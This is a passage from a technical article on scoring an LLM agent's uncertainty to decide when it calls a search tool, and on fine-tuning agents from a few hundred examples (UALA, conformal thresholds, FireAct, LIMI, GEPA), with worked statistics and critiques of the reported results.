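The prompt probably explains why the two scores agree so closely. In its worked examples, the chain of thought ends with a phrase such as "so the answer is Richard Nixon", and the next line repeats the name as the answer. A model that follows this pattern copies its own text in the final line, so every token there is likely to have a probability near 1. The z values are then almost equal, and entropy is almost exactly log n. Fixing this would require both removing the softmax and scoring the answer where the model first states it, because probabilities near 1 on a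 copied name carry little information about whether the name is right.

This criticism rests on the formulas as printed, and Han and colleagues' code may differ from them. The log-sum is n times the normalised product, so the two should often choose different questions. Yet they gave identical accuracy and numbers of tool calls with both models and all three threshold rules tested, which hints that the code does differ.

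A length score can still be useful because long answers are harder to match exactly to a reference answer. Length may therefore predict failure on HotpotQA even though it doesn't measure the model's knowledge. Han and colleagues report that uncertainty was 0.68 higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. If the score is close to log n, wrong answers had about twice as many tokens, because e^0.68 is 1.97. This estimate is rough because their test statistic corresponds to only 30 right and 30 wrong answers. Some of the long answers may also have been correct but in the wrong form. For those, a search would improve the HotpotQA score by shortening the answer without making it more accurate.

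Yang and colleagues tested the four formulas without the second softmax on 1,000 science questions. AUROC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.71, and the log-sum was best with both models they used. They had fine-tuned these models to take account of their own uncertainty, so the values may not carry over to an ordinary model. Because the log-sum grows with length, they scored only the sentence that contains the decision. Anyone with a few hundred labelled answers can check whether the chosen score has a higher AUROC than answer length alone.

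### Scoring by disagreement between samples

UALA's second kind of score compares several answers to the same question instead of using token probabilities. The model first gives a main answer by always choosing the most probable next token. It then answers the question nine more times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes it choose tokens partly at random. The uncertainty, u, is the fraction of these nine answers that differ from the main answer. If three differ, u is 3/9, or 0.33. The problem with the softmax does not affect this score or the score for one-token answers.

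Disagreement separated right from wrong answers better on HotpotQA. The average gap was 0.44, or about four of the nine samples. In units of the standard deviation the gap was 1.53, compared with 0.78 for the token-based score. If both scores had bell-shaped distributions, those gaps would imply AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.71. On StrategyQA and MMLU, where the token-based score uses the real probability of a single token, the order reversed: the standardised gaps were 0.89 and 0.98 for disagreement, and 1.09 and 1.21 for the token. (The significance tests for disagreement are too favourable. The reported values for HotpotQA fit 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and there were only 500 questions.)

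Sampling requires generating much more text. With ChatGPT on the 500 HotpotQA questions, the token-based version of UALA produced about 87,000 output tokens and the sampling version about 460,000. The sampling version also produced more than using ReAct on every question, which took about 308,000 tokens, even though it made fewer searches.

The score also depends on exact wording. Suppose the main answer is "Arthur's Magazine", and the nine samples are "Arthur's Magazine" five times, "the magazine Arthur's" three times and "First for Women" once. Four of the nine samples are worded differently from the main answer, so u is 0.44, although only one names a different magazine.

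Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, corrects for this. It first groups the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model can judge. The score is then

−Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of samples in group c. (The original version weights the samples by their token probabilities, but simple counting works with any model.) In the example there are two groups, with shares of 8/9 and 1/9, and the semantic entropy is 0.35. Treating the three wordings as three different answers gives 0.94, and nine different answers would give log 9, or 2.20.

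*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty, describes semantic entropy as often more stable than the probability of a single token. It requires drawing several samples and comparing their meanings, so it takes more compute than many other scores. Both semantic entropy and simple disagreement fail when a model repeats the same false answer in all nine samples, because they then give an uncertainty of zero.

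### Choosing the threshold

For token-based scores, Han and colleagues have the model answer 500 labelled questions without tools and use its correct answers as the calibration set. They set the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of these answers' uncertainty scores, the value that 90% of the scores do not exceed. With 178 correct answers sorted from least to most uncertain, the threshold is roughly the score of the 160th. The agent then calls the search tool unnecessarily for about 10% of the questions it would have answered correctly without it.

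They also tried setting the threshold at the highest or the average uncertainty among the right answers. The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty formula. With ChatGPT and the entropy score, the highest value led to 114 tool calls and 35.8% accuracy, the 0.9 quantile to 403 calls and 38.2%, and the average to 1,531 calls and 33.0%. The average sent so many questions to search that the agent did worse than the model without any tool, which got 34.8% right. More searching hurt here because ReAct got only 32.0% right when used on all 500 questions.

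The sampling version does use the average, because its score has only ten possible values and is often zero for right answers. This version made 1,183 tool calls on HotpotQA, nearly three times as many as the token-based version. The two versions therefore differ in how often they search as well as in how they measure uncertainty, so comparing their final accuracy does not show which score is better.

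Thresholds do not transfer well between tasks. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* recommends UALA as a simple starting point for agents, but says the right threshold depends on the domain and should be tuned on a validation set. Han and colleagues also list as a limitation of UALA that each task needs a new calibration set and choice of score.

### Why a few hundred examples are enough

Once the score and the 0.9 are fixed, only one number has to be estimated. Han and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set on HotpotQA using ChatGPT.

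| Right answers in the calibration set | Accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 38.2% | 403 |
| 386 | 37.6% | 503 |
| 558 | 37.6% | 503 |
| 745 | 38.2% | 485 |
| 937 | 38.2% | 485 |
| 1,132 | 37.6% | 503 |
| 1,330 | 37.6% | 503 |
| 1,546 | 37.8% | 500 |
| 1,752 | 38.2% | 485 |
| 1,960 | 38.2% | 485 |
| 2,145 | 38.2% | 485 |

Accuracy varied by 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500, and did not improve with more data. The number of tool calls varied more, by about a quarter, and took only four values. An uncertainty score that depends mainly on answer length would produce such jumps, because many answers have almost the same score and a small change in the threshold moves all of them to the other side of it.

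These sizes are numbers of right answers, not labelled questions. The row for 178 exactly matches the main experiment, which started from 500 questions, and 178 out of 500 is 35.6%, close to the model's accuracy on the test questions. Han and colleagues conclude that fewer than 200 examples could be enough, but with this model 200 right answers require about 560 labelled questions. A more accurate model needs fewer, such as 250 at 80% accuracy.

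The table has only one calibration set of each size, so it cannot show how much the threshold would change with a different 178 answers. Statistics can. If the threshold is the 0.9 quantile of n randomly chosen right answers, the fraction of all right answers that fall below it has a standard error of approximately

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 178 right answers, the standard error is 0.022, so a 95% range runs from about 86% to 94%. Of the 174 test questions that ChatGPT got right without tools, the threshold would send about 17 to the search on average, and between 10 and 25 in most repetitions. Eight searches more than the average would lower accuracy by 1.6 points even if each one turned a right answer into a wrong one. The standard error falls to 0.006 with 2,145 right answers and rises to 0.042 with 50. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to place the threshold, and a few dozen might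 be enough for a cheap tool.

The same data are also needed to choose the formula and quantile, and 500 questions are less adequate for this. At the 0.9 quantile, the five formulas reached between 38.0% and 38.2% with ChatGPT, a difference of one question, which is too small to show which formula is best. The highest figure among many combinations of formula and threshold also tends to overstate how well that combination will do on new questions, so some labelled questions should be set aside for a final test.

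### What the threshold does not control

The 0.9 quantile limits how many right answers go to the tool, but not how many wrong answers the agent accepts, because Han and colleagues discard the wrong answers before computing the quantile. They don't report how many wrong answers passed the first check on HotpotQA, but we can estimate the number from the printed totals.

ReAct made 2,114 tool calls on 500 questions with ChatGPT, or 4.2 per question. At that rate, UALA's 403 calls correspond to about 95 questions. Before any search, the model had 174 right answers and 326 wrong ones. If 10% of the right answers triggered a search, they account for 17 of the 95 questions, and the other 78 had wrong answers. The agent would then have accepted 157 right answers and 248 wrong ones without a search. By this estimate, it accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers, and 61% of the answers it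 accepted were wrong.

The estimate assumes that the doubtful questions took as many searches as the average question. With three calls per question, 57% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and with six calls, 64%. Exact match marks some good answers as wrong, so the true error rate is probably lower. A separate calculation gives a similar result. If right and wrong answers had bell-shaped distributions with a standardised gap of 0.78, a threshold that accepts 90% of the right ones would accept 69% of the wrong ones.

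The second check seems to have been equally lenient. UALA got 191 questions right in total, which leaves 34 right and 61 wrong answers from the roughly 95 searches. When a simulated person answered the questions that remained uncertain, the agent got only 16 more right, raising accuracy from 38.2% to 41.4%. It had therefore accepted about 45 of the 61 wrong answers. A threshold set from tool-free answers would have this effect if search makes a model overconfident, although a score based on length would too.

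The searches still helped, since the tool was right on about 36% of those 95 questions and the model alone on about 18%. But a score below the threshold doesn't mean an answer is probably right. When the model answers 35% of questions correctly, an answer can have a score typical of its right answers and still be more likely wrong than right.

A builder who wants to limit mistakes can keep both the right and the wrong labelled answers, apply each candidate threshold to them and count the errors among the accepted answers. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong on questions not used to choose the threshold, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 10% (a one-sided 95% bound). A builder who knows how much to penalise each outcome can instead choose the threshold with the highest average score under the decision rule. Both methods need the labels of the wrong answers, which UALA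 leaves unused.

### Turning a score into a probability

If the builder needs probabilities because costs change or there are several tools to choose between, they can use temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression. All three fit a curve that maps raw scores to probabilities, and they differ mainly in how flexible that curve is.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident. This works well for classifiers and multiple-choice questions, but it is badly suited to a single score for whether an answer is right. For such a score, the corrected probability is σ(z/T), where z is the log-odds of the raw confidence. This is Platt scaling's curve σ(az + b) with b fixed at 0. A raw confidence of 0.9 gives z = 2.2, and raising T moves the corrected probability towards 0.5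 but never below it, so no temperature can correct the scores if answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 35% of the time.

Platt scaling can shift all the scores up or down by changing b. It assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the score increases. If accuracy rises quickly at low scores and then stays flat, the fitted curve will be wrong in places however many examples there are.

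Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve shape. It fits the rising step function that best matches the labelled outcomes, merging neighbouring scores whenever a higher score has a lower success rate. Each step is the fraction of right answers in its group, so its precision depends on the size of the group. With 300 labelled answers, half of them right, the overall accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the function has ten steps with 30 answers each, a step near 50% has a standard error of 9 points. Platt scaling is therefore usually safer with a few hundred examples, and isotonic regression becomes a good option with a thousand or more.

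None of these corrections makes a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Applied to UALA's average score on HotpotQA, Platt scaling would give every three-token answer the same calibrated probability of being right.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any model and any score. Lin and colleagues call such guarantees distribution-free, meaning that they don't require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

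Suppose there are n calibration examples and the builder wants a new example to fall within the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that it lands in the first k places is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument requires only that the order in which the examples arrived carries no information, a condition called exchangeability.

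For 178 right answers and α = 0.1, k is 162 and the guaranteed chance is 162/179, or 90.5%. UALA's quantile is within a place or two of that rank, so UALA is very nearly a conformal method. Han and colleagues take the quantile from work by Ren and colleagues on robots that ask for help, which uses conformal prediction explicitly. In that work, the threshold selects a set of plausible actions that contains a correct one with the chosen probability, and the robot asks a person when the set has more than one action. UALA has no such set, and its near-guarantee covers only the model's right answers, of which the agent accepts about 90%.

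The builder can use the same arithmetic to limit how often the agent accepts wrong answers, by calibrating on wrong answers instead. The 500 labelled questions yielded 322 of them. If the agent accepts only answers that are less uncertain than the 32nd most certain wrong answer, the chance that it accepts a new wrong answer is at most 32/323, or 9.9%.

However, the guarantee does not limit how many right answers the agent rejects. If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions with the standardised gap of 0.78 from HotpotQA, the agent would accept only about 31% of its right answers and send roughly 410 of the 500 questions elsewhere. With the gap of 1.53 for disagreement between samples, it would accept about 60% of its right answers. Sending so many questions to a search tool that is right about a third of the time would be pointless, so a limit this strict makes sense only if the questions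 go to a reliable person or a much better tool. With a better score, the agent would reject fewer right answers under the same guarantee, while more calibration data would mostly make the threshold more precise.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the share accepted for any one set of 178 right answers can easily be 88% or 93%. The guarantee can fail altogether if users start asking different kinds of questions or the provider updates the model.

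| Method | What it estimates | Labelled answers needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | About a hundred or more | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A few hundred | None |
| Isotonic regression | A step function with as many steps as the data support | Preferably a thousand or more | None for a small sample |
| Conformal threshold | One number | At least 9 for a 90% guarantee, a few hundred for a stable threshold | A chosen share of one class of answers falls within the threshold, on average |

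The amounts for the three scaling methods are judgements based on how many quantities each method estimates. They also assume that the labelled data include enough correct and incorrect answers. A set of 300 answers with only ten mistakes provides little information about when the model is wrong.

### Which models still provide token probabilities

Han and colleagues ran their experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because it returned the log-probability ("logprob") of each token, which many of the strongest commercial models no longer return.

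OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so they provide no token probabilities. With GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which have it, the builder must choose between token probabilities and reasoning. A score obtained without reasoning may be a poor guide to the answers the same model gives with reasoning.

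Even where logprobs are available, they may be incomplete. Users in the OpenAI forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token when reasoning was switched off. Requests for two or more alternative tokens failed on GPT-5.2, and at first on GPT-5.4. This would not stop UALA, which needs only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the logprobs came back empty when the model had to answer in a fixed data format. This is a more serious problem because many agents rely on such formats.

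Google's Gemini 3 models have stopped returning token log probabilities (logprobs). In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models were working as intended. That user could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported losing them on 2.5 as well. According to that second discussion, requests that had been working began to fail from one day to the next. An agent that depended on a logprob threshold would have stopped working too.

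Anthropic's Claude models do not provide token probabilities through the company's OpenAI-compatible interface. Its compatibility page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field as always empty. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give full access to token probabilities, so they are the most dependable option for a token-based threshold.

Sampling works with all of these models, since it only requires asking the same question several times, but developers can't always sample the way UALA does. OpenAI also tells them to remove the temperature setting when GPT-6 is reasoning, so they can't fix it at 0.7 for the nine samples or force the model to give its most probable answer as the main one. They can still measure disagreement at the default setting, but they have to re-estimate the threshold from answers sampled the same way.

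## Fine-tuning an agent on a few hundred examples

Fine-tuning can make an agent better at searching and reasoning, which a threshold can't do. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the fine-tuning method that Han and colleagues later compared with UALA.

### Turning labelled questions into trajectories

FireAct uses a stronger model, the teacher, to turn labelled questions into trajectories:

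1. GPT-4 receives a question from HotpotQA's training set, a few worked examples and a Google search tool, and produces a ReAct trajectory.
2. The researchers keep the trajectory only if it ends in the right answer.
3. They fine-tune a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the thoughts and actions in the trajectories they kept.
4. The student answers new questions with the search tool, but without any worked examples in its prompt.

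The reference answers matter only in step 2. GPT-4 got 42% of HotpotQA questions right with this kind of prompt, so it would need about 1,200 labelled questions to produce 500 successes if it tried each one once. Chen and colleagues drew on a pool of 2,000 questions. Someone with 500 labelled questions and an equally accurate teacher would get about 210 trajectories. Retrying the failed questions would add more, but some of the extra answers would be right by luck, and comparing final answers can't detect that.

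### What the student learns to predict

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, θ, to lower the loss

L(θ) = −(1/|M|) Σ_{t ∈ M} log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The tokens of a trajectory, starting with the question, are x_1, x_2, ..., and M is the set of positions that the student predicts. At each of these positions, the student assigns a probability to the teacher's next token, given the teacher's text so far. Each token's term in the sum has the same formula as UALA's uncertainty score for a one-token answer, so the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probabilities raise the loss most.

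M usually contains the thoughts and actions but not the observations, because those come from the search engine. Training on the observations too made little difference in FireAct. Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, answered 26.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly with them and 26.0% without them.

The loss gives every token the same weight, so it penalizes a badly chosen word in a search query no more than one in a thought, even though the bad query can ruin the answer. The loss also does not depend on whether the answer is right, so success affects training only through the choice of trajectories in step 2.

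LoRA replaces a weight matrix W in the model's calculations with

W + (α/r)BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The rank, r, is a small number such as 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 64 reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to 0.52 million, or about 3%. But the added matrix can respond to at most r independent patterns in its input, whereas full fine-tuning changes W itself and can change the response to all 4,096.

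With Llama-2-7B, LoRA needed one consumer graphics card for training and produced 38 MB of matrices, while full fine-tuning needed four data-centre cards and produced a 14 GB model. Full fine-tuning reached 30.2% and LoRA 26.2%, each with a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

### What FireAct achieved in 2023

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 500 GPT-4 trajectories and tested them on 500 other HotpotQA questions. They used LoRA for the Llama models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

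| Model | ReAct prompt, no training | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 | 11.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 | 13.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.4 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20.8 | 29.0 | 8.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 7.8 |

Every gain is at least twice its standard error, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 came close to the 42.0% scored by its teacher, GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored slightly higher, 45.0%, when it used chain of thought without search, so the method the students imitated may not have been the teacher's best.

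The benefit was less certain on other kinds of question. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that a single Google search can't answer, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 44.0% and prompted GPT-3.5 scored 40.8%, a difference of four questions. Training Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA raised its Bamboogle score from 11.2% to 35.2% when both versions had worked examples in the prompt, but lowered its StrategyQA score from 59.0% to 52.0%. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, and the model had seen few of those in training.

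### How many trajectories the students needed

GPT-3.5 made nearly half of its eventual gain with 100 trajectories, reaching about 35%, and improved little after 200. The Llama models could not learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200 trajectories, but they gave usable results with 500, and most improved again with 1,000. Llama-2-13B needed 1,000 trajectories to match what GPT-3.5 achieved with 100.

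So the about 210 trajectories that a teacher like GPT-4 would produce from 500 labelled questions would have been enough for GPT-3.5 but probably not for Llama-2. Llama-2 may have failed partly because it was trained too briefly. The Llama models went through their data 30 times in batches of 16, or about 940 weight updates for 500 trajectories. If the smaller sets also got 30 passes, 100 trajectories gave only about 190 updates, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer examples from that of less training.

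### Bad search results and running costs

Chen and colleagues also made the search tool unreliable, so that half of the searches returned either "None" or a result from an unrelated search.

| GPT-3.5 | Normal search | Half the results "None" | Half the results unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompt | 31.4% | 20.8% | 22.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 39.2% | 33.6% | 37.2% |

When searches returned unrelated results, the prompted agent's score fell by 8.8 points and the fine-tuned agent's by only 2.0. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's trajectories already contained useless searches, so the fine-tuned agent had seen how to continue after one. An agent that ignored its search tool would also be robust, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 scored only 28.0% with chain of thought and no search. The test is weak evidence of how the agents would handle deliberately misleading results,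 which may look relevant.

Fine-tuning also made the agent faster, because a prompted agent has to process its worked examples again at every round and the fine-tuned one has none. The average time per question fell from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. The cost per question fell from $0.0026 to $0.0022, even though OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for a fine-tuned model. At that rate, the saving would cover the cost of a training run, about $10, after roughly 25,000 questions, not counting GPT-4's fees for the trajectories. In 2023, speed and accuracy were therefore better reasons than cost to fine-tune GPT-3.5.

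### Learning when to skip the search

An agent trained only on trajectories with searches tends to search for everything. To correct this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 500 questions by chain of thought and kept the 187 it got right. They rewrote each as a single-round ReAct trajectory, with the reasoning as the thought and the answer as the action. In their comparison, GPT-3.5 trained on these and the 500 search trajectories scored 41.0% with an average of 2.7 rounds per question, while GPT-3.5 trained on the search trajectories alone scored 39.4% with 3.2 rounds. The model learned to skip some searches without any uncertainty score or threshold.

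The researchers compare the 41.0% with 32.4% for choosing a method at random. That is a low bar. The 32.4% is the average score of four methods, two of which involve no fine-tuning:

- direct answers from a prompt: 22.4%
- chain of thought from a prompt: 28.0%
- fine-tuned ReAct: 39.4%
- fine-tuned Reflexion, a version of ReAct in which the model pauses to review its progress: 39.8%

Always using the best of the four methods gives 39.8%, and the mixed agent beat that by only six questions out of 500. Choosing the best method for each question would give 52.0%, the share of questions that at least one of the four answered correctly. No real agent could reach this figure without knowing the right answers in advance, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky. But the 11-point gap between the mixed agent and this ideal suggests that fine-tuning missed much of the benefit of choosing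 well.

The effect was much larger on StrategyQA. GPT-3.5 prompted to use search scored 61.0%. Fine-tuning it on search trajectories from HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU lowered the score to 55.5%, while adding chain-of-thought examples from all three to the training set raised it to 72.9%. The second training set was nearly twice as large, which may account for some of the difference. But the first set already included 388 successful search trajectories for StrategyQA, and the score still fell. On MMLU, no fine-tuned version matched the 68.6% that GPT-3.5 got by answering directly.

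Like the GPT-4o labels in SMART, these chain-of-thought examples reflect the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's, so they could teach GPT-3.5 to guess. It is safer to include an example that answers without searching only if the student usually gets that question right on its own. This requires first running the student on every labelled question.

### Code agents with 500 to 2,000 trajectories

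FireAct's trajectories last about three rounds. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Yunze Han, 2026; not the Han of the UALA paper) studies much longer ones, averaging 64 turns and 47,000 tokens, in which an agent tries to fix a bug in a real software project. Han used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of these trajectories, taken from an existing collection of 67,074, about half of which had ended in a successful repair.

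The main test was the loss on 200 efficient, successful trajectories held out from training. It fell from 0.910 before training to 0.474 after training on 500 randomly chosen trajectories, 0.414 after 1,000 and 0.387 after 2,000. More than four fifths of that drop came from the first 500. The typical probability the model assigned to the actual next token rose from 0.40 to 0.62, 0.66 and 0.68.

Choosing the trajectories carefully made little difference at this scale. Using only successful ones was no better than sampling from the whole collection (0.479 against 0.474 with 500 trajectories). Picking the most efficient and varied successful ones lowered the loss by less than 1% with 500 or 1,000 trajectories, and by 3.6% with 2,000. For a small dataset, time seems better spent collecting more examples than ranking them.

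However, a lower loss doesn't mean that the agent repairs more software. Han did not measure repairs, because models of this size succeed about 1% of the time and detecting a difference would require thousands of tests. None of the 16 fine-tuned versions produced a well-formed call in the data format that the tools required. Such calls made up at most 3% of the turns in the training data, so the models trained on few examples of them. The training context also held only 32,768 tokens, less than an average trajectory, so the models may never have trained on the ends of many trajectories.

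The obstacle FireAct found with Llama-2 therefore still existed in 2026, at least for small models. Anyone who fine-tunes on a few hundred trajectories should count how many of the agent's actions the tools accept before looking at the loss. Software that forces the output into a valid format can fix this problem without more examples. Larger models may also get more from the same amount of data. Han cites an earlier project, SWE-Gym, which reported a 14% gain on a standard software repair test after training a 32-billion-parameter model on fewer than 500 successful trajectories.

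### Getting more from each trajectory

When the teacher usually fails, keeping only its successes wastes most of the labelled tasks. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to use the failures. They had two Llama models, the larger with 405 billion parameters, attempt tasks on popular websites, such as finding a hotel in New Orleans for three people on 8 February. Other models then checked each condition separately, which in this example meant the city, the date and the number of guests.

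If a trajectory met some of the conditions, the researchers cut it off at the point where it had met the most of them. If the agent had stopped too early, they rewrote the task to match what it had achieved. For example, if an agent set the city and date but not the number of guests, its trajectory would become a correct example for a task that doesn't mention guests.

Of 150,000 trajectories, about 16,000 succeeded completely and 65,000 had a usable part. The researchers trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with LoRA and tested it on 120 booking tasks. It completed 25.0% of them after training on complete successes and 29.9% after training on the usable parts, a difference of about six tasks that could easily be chance. A run that also used the unsuccessful trajectories gave 29.4%, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than cutting trajectories down to their usable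 parts. LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning (29.9% against 28.4%). FireAct found the opposite, but neither difference is large enough to settle which method is better.

This is far more data than a few hundred examples, and the experiment didn't test a small set. But the idea could still help with less data, because at the same success rates, 300 tasks would give about 32 complete successes and 130 usable parts. The student also did better than the 405-billion-parameter teacher, which completed 22.5% of the tasks with a prompt. The teacher's accuracy doesn't necessarily limit the student's, since the student learns only from selected attempts.

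Successful trajectories can contain wasted steps too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, asked GPT-5.4 to mark which rounds of a trajectory produced something that a later round used, then removed the rounds that contributed nothing. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B on 6,196 trajectories and tested it on 1,101 questions about images from four collections. Average accuracy was 44.7% without training, 48.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.0% after fine-tuning on the shortened trajectories. The 1.6-point gain from shortening is about the size of the sampling error. The agent also used 14,700 tokens per question instead of 20,900, which is a more convincing improvement.

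When a language model shortened the training examples by deleting rounds that only looked redundant, accuracy fell to 44.3%, about the same as without training. Some of the deleted rounds contained facts that later thoughts relied on, so the student learned to cite things it had never looked up. Removing true dead ends may also hurt accuracy if, as FireAct's results suggest, agents learn from them how to recover from a bad search.

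Qwen3-VL gained only 3.7 points from fine-tuning on more than 6,000 ordinary trajectories, while GPT-3.5 gained 7.8 from 500. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a recent model that can already use tools probably has less to learn from imitation.

### LIMI and its 78 examples

In *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for small datasets. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories. Its average score on AgencyBench, a test of programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A smaller version, with 106 billion parameters, went from 17.0% to 34.3%.

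These 78 examples took a lot of work to produce. Sixty of the tasks came from professional developers and researchers, and 18 came from a pool of several thousand that GPT-5 had written from changes to public software projects. Four doctoral students worked through the 78 tasks with GPT-5, repeating each one until it succeeded. The average trajectory has 42,400 tokens, so the dataset contains about 3.3 million tokens and is larger than the number of examples suggests.

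The test is also small. AgencyBench has ten tasks, most with several parts, so one task can move the average by up to ten points. One of the ten is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, starting with the rules and ending with an advanced computer opponent. The paper illustrates its queries with a Gomoku task that follows the same stages, but doesn't say whether that task was in the training set. If it was, part of the gain comes from training on a test task.

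The improvement appears much smaller on seven other tests of coding and tool use. The table's averages for these tests are recalculated from the paper's scores for each test. The researchers recorded the training trajectories and ran AgencyBench in SII CLI, a command-line program.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | After fine-tuning on 78 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| Seven other tests, with SII CLI | 42.1 | 45.6 |
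| The same seven tests, without SII CLI | 48.7 | 49.7 |

The paper reports a larger gain for the tests with SII CLI, from 43.0 to 57.2, but those averages include AgencyBench. The 57.2 may be a mistake, because the averaging method that gives 43.0 for GLM-4.5 gives 54.0 for the fine-tuned model when applied to the printed scores. GLM-4.5 did worse on the seven tests with SII CLI than without it, which suggests that the program itself hurt its performance. The fine-tuned model had probably learned, among other things, how to use the program.

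Xiao and colleagues argue that careful selection matters more than quantity, because GLM-4.5 scored only 47.8% on AgencyBench after training on 10,000 examples from another collection. But those examples came from a different source and cover different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality or quantity. Fine-tuning can also do harm. Training on another collection of 260 trajectories lowered the score from 45.1% to 29.2%, and training on one of 7,610 lowered it to 36.7%. A few dozen examples that closely match the agent's real tasks and tools can evidently help more than thousands that don't, but LIMI is weak evidence that 78 examples can make an agent better in general.

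### Reinforcement learning from the agent's own attempts

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The agent attempts each labelled question many times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more probable. In GRPO, a common version, an attempt counts as good if it scored above the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If the agent always fails a question, or always gets it right, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from that question. A set of a few hundred questions may therefore contain far fewer that the agent can learn from.

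There is little evidence on agents trained this way with very few tasks. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with LoRA, with 24,000 attempts for each of six kinds of task. That would be 80 attempts per question if there were 300 labelled questions. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 42.3% to 43.3%. The scores are consistent with a test set of 300 questions, in which case the gain was three questions. On the 30 problems of AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 38.0%. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for GRPO, though they report similar results with full fine-tuning.

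### Improving the prompt instead of the weights

The rival method, GEPA, uses the labelled examples to rewrite the agent's instructions and leaves its weights alone. It divides the examples into a set for feedback and a set for choosing between prompts, and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent attempts a few questions from the feedback set with one of the current prompts.
2. A language model reads the trajectories, the scores and any comments on what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt.
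3. The agent tries the same questions with the new prompt. If the average score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one question, favouring prompts that did best on many.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. Step 4 stops the search from getting stuck on one early success. When Agrawal and colleagues always revised the best prompt instead, Qwen3-8B reached 58.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 62.3% under GEPA.

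GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's score on HotpotQA from 42.3% to 62.3%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 38.0% to 69.0%. Across all six tasks, it raised the average score by 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's by 3.7. GRPO did better only on AIME-2025, where GEPA reached 32.0%. This is consistent with the fact that a prompt can explain how to search but can't easily make a model better at mathematics.

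One of the prompts GEPA rewrote is for the second of the two searches the system runs on each question. The original was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA replaced it with an instruction to work out what is still missing and search for that. In the new prompt's example, the question asks about a wider region and the summary gives the population of a small parish, so the query should name the region.

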